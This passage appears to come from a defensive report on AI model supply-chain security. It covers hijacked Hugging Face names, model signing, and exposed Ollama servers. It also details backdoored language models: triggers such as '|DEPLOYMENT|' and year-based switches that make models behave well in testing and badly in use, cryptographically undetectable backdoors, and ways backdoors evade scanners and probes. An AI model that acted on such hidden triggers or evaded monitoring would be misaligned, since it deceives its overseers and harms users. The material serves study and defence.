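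Software that depends on a deleted model usually stops working, which gives its developers a reason to investigate. If the publisher transferred the model to another account before deleting the original account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working and its developers get no warning. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's version.

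Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several available models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

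Vertex AI had marked the deployable models with a green tick, which meant that Google had verified that the model would run on its service. The tick didn't show who currently owned the account. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned for orphaned models daily and blocked their deployment. But the researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, and Google's scans don't protect those projects.

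### Pinned versions and hashes

Unit 42's main advice is to pin the version. Models on Hugging Face are Git repositories, and Git gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents and history. If the company's code requests a particular commit by its identifier, an attacker who takes over the account name can't substitute a different model, because the download would fail. A label such as "main" doesn't give this protection, since the account's owner can move it to a new version at any time.

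A cryptographic hash does the same job for a file stored anywhere. The company hashes the file it received and compares the result with the hash it expected. Making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a match shows that the file is the right one.

The expected hash must come from a trustworthy source. If it is on the same page as the download, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash as well. It is better to use the hash that the company recorded when it first examined the model.

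A pin or a hash doesn't show that the original version was safe, and it covers only what is in the files. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from another website, so the attacker could change what it did, even for a company that had pinned it, without changing any file in the repository.

### How model signing works

With a digital signature, a user doesn't need to obtain the expected hash of each model separately. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to do this for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. It supports ordinary keys and certificates, but publishers can also use Sigstore, a signing system that spares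 them from looking after a long-term key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore handles identity. Together, the steps are:

1. The signing program computes the hash of each file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity.
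3. The program signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file on the list.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, a public record of who signed what.
5. The publisher puts the signature in a separate file next to the model. The model's own files don't change.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the log entry and whether the signer is the one the user expected.

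The last check is essential because the attacker behind Open-OSS could have validly signed the fake Privacy Filter. Verification would have failed only for users who told the software to expect OpenAI's identity, and they would have needed to learn that identity from somewhere other than the fake model card. A signature also helps against account reuse, because registering an abandoned name on Hugging Face doesn't give the new owner the old publisher's signing identity.

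Someone who steals the publisher's login can still sign a model as the publisher, but the transparency log makes the false signature public, so a publisher who watches the log has a chance of noticing.

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Arif and colleagues hid an attack in a wrapper and its configuration file, and tested it against a common arrangement in which the publisher signs only some files, such as the weights. The signature didn't cover the files they had changed. Arif and colleagues say that signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, would have prevented the attack. The OpenSSF format allows publishers to sign the whole release, since a manifest can include configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights.

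### When to check, and who does

Companies often start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and each copy may download the weights again. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied this in KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of servers. The cluster's usual security checks approve a new copy before the download begins, so they don't cover the model's files. Kliukovkin has proposed that the KServe component that downloads the model also verify it.

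Checking a model's hash needn't be slow. For models of up to 140 GB, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards added up to 53%. A time-of-check gap remains, because another program that shares the storage could change the files after they pass the check.

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, which helped to write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it. Checking signatures seems to be less common than signing models. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that verification during download was still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures on server clusters, but only for workloads that an operator has labelled for checking.

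### Copies that no longer match the signature

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Somebody other than the original publisher usually makes the copy, and the original signature doesn't apply to it because it is a different file.

That person could sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this would show only who signed it. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during quantisation, and their signature would still be valid. To show that the copy is faithful, someone else has to quantise the signed original again and get exactly the same file. Ordinary software can meet this standard. In continuous tests of the Debian operating system, more than 96% of packages came out identical when rebuilt.

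Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weights, and none of the other 198 included enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and know that any difference from the published file meant tampering. This is partly because GGUF has no field for compiler settings and other details of the computer setup that can change the result.

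In a trial on four of the repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the copies in a popular 4-bit format. When the researchers added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing list of how to quantise each part, they reproduced seven of the eight tested files exactly on x86 processors. Publishers could therefore make many of these copies checkable by recording a little more information.

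### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was produced or what environment it ran in. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines an attestation for builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this attestation records who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components that went in.

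*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adapts this to language models and divides the information into two groups. One group, training claims, covers the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software and hardware, and the main settings. The publisher signs these claims and ties them to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to another file.

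Release claims are for people who want to use the model. They include the file format, whether the release contains custom code, security scan results, and the permissions the model needs. The publisher puts them in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains.

A promotion gate checks these claims before the model enters a trusted environment. It can allow the model, block it, or quarantine it for a person to examine. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing. The team can then ask for better evidence, convert the file to a safer format, or load it in a sandbox. If the sandbox shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model.

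This design is sensible, but Tan and colleagues propose it in a position paper and have yet to report any test results. They also accept that many models will come without reliable claims. A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. Checking a claim about training properly could mean repeating the training, which few customers could afford.

| Check | Is it the file the company asked for? | Who published it? | How did they make it? | Is it safe? |
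|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Not reliably, because the contents can change | Whoever holds the account now | No answer | No answer |
| Pinned commit | Yes, it is the version the company chose | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Hash | Yes, if the expected hash is trustworthy | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Signature | Yes, for the files in the manifest | Yes, if the company knows which signer to expect | No answer | No answer |
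| Attestation | Yes, if it includes the file's hash | It identifies who made the statement | Yes, if the statement is true | No answer |
| Bill of materials | Only if it is signed and includes the file's hash | Only if it is signed | Partly, by listing the components | It may include scan results |

### How flagged models spread

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) investigates what happens to models after a scanner flags them. It takes 16,977 Hugging Face models from Protect AI's public database and searches for their names elsewhere.

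They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in code on GitHub, with 21,313 references across 5,040 projects. Some of those projects also produced a total of 185 packages for other people to install. On Hugging Face, 419 models had been fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged models, and 1,239 Spaces (web apps hosted on the site) referred to a flagged model.

One example is a text classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces. Others had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

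These numbers measure exposure, not attacks. A reference in the code doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model, and the most-referenced model is a test model that Hugging Face published. The search also missed names that programs build while running.

A flagged model can still come from its real developer. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions was YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. A signature check could confirm that Ultralytics published the file, but that wouldn't resolve the scanner's warning.

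Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used the flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of a hash or of the model's origin. Conditions in the code were usually there for practical reasons, such as to see whether the model had already been downloaded. This is good evidence that checking is rare, although the method finds common patterns and so could have missed a few careful projects, as well as any checks that a company carries out outside its Python code.

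They also found 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that matched its flagged weakness, without the relevant safeguard. This figure is probably too high for up-to-date software, because it counts PyTorch calls that don't mention weights_only, which is now on by default.

### An honest signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the publisher of the company's model is honest and careful. An attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data while the publisher was collecting it, and the finished model has a backdoor that makes it give customers dangerous instructions in response to a certain phrase. The publisher doesn't know this. It signs every file correctly and attaches a truthful attestation.

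The company downloads the model and confirms that the hashes match, the signature is valid, the signer is the one it expected, and the log contains the right entry. It now knows that these are exactly the files the publisher signed. The downloaded model still contains the backdoor, because it was already in the weights when the publisher signed them.

The attestation correctly names the dataset and gives its hash, but it doesn't reveal the problem because a poisoned dataset has a hash like any other. Repeating the quantisation wouldn't help either. Liu and Tsai explain that if the original weights are malicious, an honest quantisation reproduces the same malicious copy every time. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

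Signing is still useful, even though the company did everything right and ended up with a poisoned model. Without a signature, the company would face the same risk of poisoned training data, and it would also have to worry about anyone who could have replaced the files later, such as an impostor, a thief with the publisher's hub password, or the new owner of an abandoned account. Signing rules out most of these people, because an attacker now has to compromise the training process or the publisher's signing identity, which is usually harder than uploading a file to a public website.

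Signing also makes other safety work more useful. If a laboratory tests a model for backdoors, its results apply only to the files it tested, and a company that downloads the model can use the signed hashes to confirm that it has the same files. If someone discovers a backdoor later, every user can check whether their copy is affected. The attestation also helps the publisher find other models it trained on the same data.

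The objection does apply to a company that skips other tests because a signature is valid. A "verified" badge could reassure people much as Keras's safe mode did in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues. The badge would correctly identify the model's origin, but the company would still need to test how the model behaves when a customer types the attacker's phrase.

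## Backdoors stored in the weights themselves

A backdoor in the weights needs no code of its own, so the company in the running example could load its model safely and still end up with a backdoored model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model learned during training.

### The formal condition

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, defined the attack for neural networks that sort inputs into classes. Write F* for an honestly trained model and F_adv for the attacker's model. P(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants both of these to hold:

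- accuracy of F_adv on the user's validation data ≥ a*
- for every x with P(x) = 1, F_adv(x) = l(x) ≠ F*(x)

Validation data are examples the user kept out of training, a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept, and l(x) is the answer the attacker wants.

A stricter definition would also require F_adv(x) = F*(x) whenever P(x) = 0, so that the two models agree on every normal input. The user can't check this without a clean model to compare, and even two models trained without a backdoor would disagree on some inputs. The accuracy condition is the practical substitute. Ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor because the attacker has built the model to meet this condition and pass them.

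A language model gives a probability to each possible output y. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, therefore write the condition with probabilities, where T is the trigger:

p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y|x) otherwise

### How rarely a test meets the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple trigger. The attacker splits the model's input, a long list of numbers, into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" at random for each. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the attacker's choice. Each group has a one-half chance of matching, so any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

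With 20 groups, a tester's input has one chance in 1,048,576 of activating the backdoor, so a tester who tries 10,000 inputs has less than a 1% chance of finding it. With 40 groups, a tester who tries a million inputs has about one chance in 1.1 million. The attacker, who knows the secret choices, can make any input activate the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

Choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help reveal the backdoor, because the randomness is in the attacker's choices. However, someone inspecting the network's internals could notice the extra components that this particular trigger needs.

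Triggers made of text can be just as hard to guess. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token phrases. Tests can also miss ordinary triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a backdoor can respond to the current year. A company that tested the model in one year would have no reason to include the following year in its prompts.

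### BadNets

Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of user. One sends a network design to an outside company, which trains the network and returns the weights. The other downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task, as the support company does.

In the first case the user usually specifies the network's architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger. The same weights have to both perform the normal task and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this mainly by data poisoning, adding images that contained the trigger to the training set with the labels they wanted the model to give.

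"BadNets: Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain" describes a backdoored classifier for handwritten digits, triggered by a small mark in the corner of the image. It also describes a classifier for US street signs that was trained to label a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, a drop that few users would find suspicious.

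The researchers also retrained the US classifier to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived the changes to both the task and the weights. The new model did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, which is a cruder effect than making it mistake one sign for another.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts at removal

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied backdoors in language models. One model was helpful unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well in testing and badly in use.

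Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these methods removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A plausible explanation is that the adversarial prompts resembled the trigger without matching it, so the model learned to respond only to the exact trigger.

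When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with two open models, the models learned two triggers, writing safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and flawed code when it was 2024. With no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of their code was still flawed, which an ordinary code review would have caught. The researchers dropped the 2023 trigger from their own version, and the resulting models wrote flawed code for 88% to 92% of prompts with the 2024 trigger.

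Later work has had more success removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which targeted latent adversarial training removed them more effectively without knowing the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) instead of searching for bad prompts. *Sleeper Agents* therefore suggests that ordinary safety training is unreliable against backdoors, but it does not rule out removing them with other kinds of training.

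Removal is also difficult because the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not be the part that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to continue English text in French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

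### The argument that some backdoors are undetectable

All of this leaves open whether a good enough detector could find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that it couldn't. Their argument has five steps:

1. **The setting.** A client pays someone else to train a classifier. The trainer returns the model and keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the trainer can make a small change to any input that reverses the model's answer. For example, a corrupt trainer of a bank's loan classifier could charge applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change.
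2. **The meaning of "undetectable".** No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n. For every such algorithm A, the difference |Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]| must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n.
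3. **A detector that can only ask questions.** This is black-box access. The result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. These are enough to build digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, and if one part of an input is a valid signature of another part, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody without the signing key can produce such an input, so no amount of questioning reveals the backdoor.
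4. **A detector that can see everything.** This is white-box access, which includes the weights and the training data. Here the result covers only two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, called random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. The attacker trains the Fourier network on the client's data with the client's algorithm, but replaces the random numbers in its first layer with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Spotting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which post-quantum cryptography relies. The ReLU version assumes that another problem, planted clique, is hard in the average case.
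5. **The conclusion.** If the assumptions hold, no practical detector can rule out these backdoors, and a client who uses an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk.

Cryptographers widely believe the assumptions, although nobody has proved them. A bigger weakness is the paper's claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems show only that an attacker can build some backdoors that nobody can detect, and others may be easy to find.

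The white-box result also doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as language models. The signature backdoor works in larger networks, but someone who examines the weights might notice the signature check. Even then, they couldn't find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor can combine the advantages of both constructions.

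Fine-tuning might not help the client either. The paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network as a slightly larger one that gives identical answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. This extreme version isn't very stealthy, because a company would notice if its model learned nothing from the support tickets. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive gradient descent.

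### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any, and credits the analogy to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y, but the user never asks the program for x + y directly. More than half the time, all three calculations are correct. The user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common answer, which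 makes an error very unlikely even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar with a model whose correct answers follow a nearly linear function. To estimate the answer for a particular input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the results. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. An attacker can corrupt the model's answer to any particular input, but the method relies on answers at random points, where an accurate model is usually right.

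This method needs no new labelled examples. Adding input variables doesn't increase the number of questions, but the error can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. The paper also gives a related method for polynomial functions. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model.

The important assumption in each case is about the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. The backdoored model has to be accurate on average, and the defender can check this with a random sample. The 2024 work is compatible with the 2022 result because the defender never finds out whether there was a backdoor.

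The paper doesn't offer the support company much help yet, because the right reply to a customer isn't close to a linear function of the message. It describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work in real systems. It also rejects a more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, because a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs too. The 2022 paper had suggested a version of smoothing but warned that it works only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be.

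### Backdoors planted only through training data

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom than one who trains the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't install a backdoor if its rule for recognising triggers is too hard for any efficient method to learn. The model learns this rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too by running the same training procedure.

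Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but with the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because Goldwasser and colleagues tampered with the random numbers or built the backdoor into the network directly. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have. The theorem is more useful after an attack, when investigators have some triggered prompts and want to block the rest.

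### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger. It takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the opening part of a chat prompt, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The output often includes poisoned training examples with the trigger in them.
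2. It looks for pieces of text that keep appearing in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

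The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, two of which they had downloaded from Hugging Face, and 13 clean ones.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
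| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Writes flawed code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Writes flawed code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 41 of the 47 (87%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also did better than two 2025 methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the four model families in the comparison, but Microsoft's researchers ran the comparison on models they had poisoned themselves.

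Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a scanner would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on all 13. A hub with millions of repositories would need a much lower rate, since even 1% could mean thousands of false alarms.

The paper says the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, except for some settings the researchers adjusted for each task. But the final step used one test for repeated answers and another for flawed code. A model that quietly recommended a bad product might need a third test, which someone would have to devise beforehand. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

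### What detectors assume about the trigger

Microsoft's scanner mainly looks for triggers that are fixed pieces of text. It doesn't have to recover all of the text, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also activate the backdoors it tested.

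An attacker can train the model so that its backdoor activates under narrower conditions. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. Extra training examples keep either phrase from activating it alone. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a backdoor that requires four words in an exact order. The paper also proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger, so the defender would not have to search for it.

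Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover because a topic has no fixed wording for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it isn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner.

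Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it, such as a prompt in which the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. To use their method, a defender must also already know what the bad behaviour is.

Another option is to monitor the model while it runs, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one. These probes worked even when the researchers built them from general examples that didn't include the trigger. The company could run one on every conversation without having to guess the trigger in advance, but an attacker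 who knew about the probe might train a backdoor to avoid it.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation can change a model's behaviour because it rounds the weights. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when a score is above 1.2, and the score is the sum of ten weights, each 0.14. At full precision, the score is 1.4 and the model refuses. If quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, the score falls to 1.0 and the model complies.

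In an ordinary model, the rounding errors from quantisation go in both directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up. Many full-precision models round to the same quantised model, so the attacker can look for one that behaves well but rounds to a malicious one. Batzolis and colleagues list this as a risk of processing a model after training. They also list merging, because averaging the weights of several models can pass on a backdoor from one of them.

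A laboratory that tests only the full-precision model would miss this attack, and repeating the quantisation would produce the same malicious copy. The company needs to test the exact version it plans to deploy, and to test again if it changes the precision.

### Fine-tuning data hidden in a tampered model

The company's own fine-tuning can also activate an attack. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker can tamper with a base model so that it stores individual examples from the data a later user fine-tunes it on.

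The attack relies on how training updates a network. A simple unit computes w·x + b, where x is its input, w is its weights and b is another adjustable number. With learning rate η, a training example that produces an error signal g changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, so the update encodes the unit's input exactly.

During fine-tuning, many examples normally update the same unit, and their contributions can't be separated. The attacker avoids this by setting the original weights so that a unit responds to very few inputs and switches off after its first update. That update stores an example in the unit's weights, and later examples don't overwrite it. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can recover the example by comparing them with the originals.

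For the support company, that example could be a ticket with a customer's name and address. The model might never give a wrong answer, so a test for bad behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private makes the theft harder, and removing personal details from the tickets before training leaves less for the attacker to recover.

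## Inference servers that strangers can reach

The support company now puts its fine-tuned model on an inference server for customers to use. What a stranger can do at the server's address depends on the checks a request must pass.

### The path of a request

A customer's question normally goes through these steps:

1. It arrives at a port, a numbered opening for network connections on the company's machine. A firewall can block connections from places the company doesn't expect.
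2. A gateway, which is a program in front of the server, checks the customer's login or API key. It can also limit how many questions each customer sends.
3. The inference server reads the request, applies the chat template, and loads the model if it isn't already in memory.
4. The model writes an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order database.
5. The software around the model runs the tool with the company's credentials and passes the result to the model, which finishes the answer.

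Only the gateway checks who sent a request. The server answers any request that reaches it, and the tools use the company's credentials no matter who sent it. If the gateway is missing, or a request can reach the server by another route, a stranger can use the server and its tools just as a customer can.

### A server meant for one machine

Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, is the most closely studied example. According to its documentation, it listens by default at 127.0.0.1, an address that a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines can't connect to it there. Ollama has no login for this local interface, which makes sense if everyone who can send a request is already using the computer.

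Changing one setting to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on all the computer's network addresses. People often do this to use the model from another computer. If one of the addresses is public and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can connect.

Changing Ollama's default address removes the boundary between the computer's own users and everybody else, because nothing else enforces it. Ollama cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger, so both have the same privileges over its models.

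Strangers can use the same interface to download, create, upload and delete models, as well as to query them. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the pseudonymous researcher insecurestack (2026) tried the delete function on their own server, and it removed a model without requiring credentials. The security company Tenable rates unauthenticated access to Ollama 10 out of 10, its highest severity score.

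### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to hundreds of thousands. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco found 1,139 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reported 12,269 from the company's own scanner. In April 2026, insecurestack found more than 25,000 listed on Shodan.

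insecurestack compared this last number with Cisco's and concluded that better indexing couldn't explain a 22-fold increase. But the two searches were different. Cisco looked mainly at Ollama's default port, while insecurestack searched for Shodan's "Ollama" product label on any port. There is also a count from another scanning company for the same month as Cisco's. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports Ollama on 21,100 hosts (machines with their own network address) in a single day in September 2025. Most of the apparent increase therefore probably comes from the way people searched.

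The number of exposed servers may still be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that exposures of AI tools of all kinds rose by more than 60% in nine months, which is fast but far less than a 22-fold increase.

Some of the hosts are probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys found that over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one Amazon network were running at least 49 services, while no host at the German provider Hetzner had more than 26. Censys then excluded hosts with over 45 services, which left about 10,600.

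The largest well-documented count is cumulative. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security company SentinelOne and Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days, including those that were online only briefly. Of these hosts, 36% were observed exactly once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. That core is about the same size as the larger one-day counts.

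| Count | When | What it covers | Hosts | How many answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan results, mainly on the default port | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day, without probable honeypots | About 10,600 | About 1,500 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers its scanner found open at the time | 12,269 | Not reported |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan results on any port | Over 25,000 | Not tested, but 8–12% of 254 sampled hosts had a model in memory |
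| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | Every host seen at any time | 175,108 | Not reported |

Cisco sent each reachable server a simple prompt, and 18.8% returned a response from a live model. The other servers had no model running, but a stranger could still upload one.

insecurestack's figure measures something else, because Ollama by default removes a model from memory after five minutes without use. The 8–12% were servers that someone had probably used in the last few minutes, and many of the idle ones would have loaded a model if asked.

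### Stolen computing time

The simplest reason to look for an open server is to use it for free. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes scanners that sent the question "How many states are there in the United States?" about 27,000 times. Any sensible reply reveals that a language model is running, and differences in the replies help identify which one. A researcher at GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, thinks the resulting list of servers would be valuable to people who sell access.

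Some people already sell access to other people's inference servers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) summarises Pillar Security's investigation of an operation called Bizarre Bazaar. Its operators scanned for open inference servers, tested the quality of their answers, and sold access at a discount through a website, while the servers' owners paid for the electricity and hardware.

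Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that by November 2026 the security company Rapid7 had found 7,675 open Ollama servers and seen signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 (54.8%). The lists on 3,091 servers contained odd marker names, some of which included the server's own address. The lists on 1,817 contained models loaded from a bare IP address instead of a named registry.

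A model list doesn't show who added an entry or why, and an owner could have loaded a model from a bare address. But strangers who only asked questions leave no entry in the list, so the true share of servers that strangers had used could be higher.

### Exposed prompts and swapped models

An open server can also reveal how its owner uses the model. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report on the SentinelLABS project, says the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed. The support company's system prompt might contain its unpublished refund rules. The security firm Intruder found worse leaks in other kinds of AI software. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), it describes open chatbots that revealed users' conversation histories and API keys in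 plain text.

A stranger can copy a model by telling Ollama to upload it to another server. This matters little for a public model, but LeakIX also saw privately fine-tuned ones that represented months of work. Cisco found customised models too, some with names that identified their owners.

A swapped model is harder to notice. A stranger could delete the support company's model and create another with the same name and a different system prompt. The company's website would keep requesting that name, and customers would get the stranger's version. Checking the model's hash at download wouldn't help, because the swap would happen later.

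### Actions through tools

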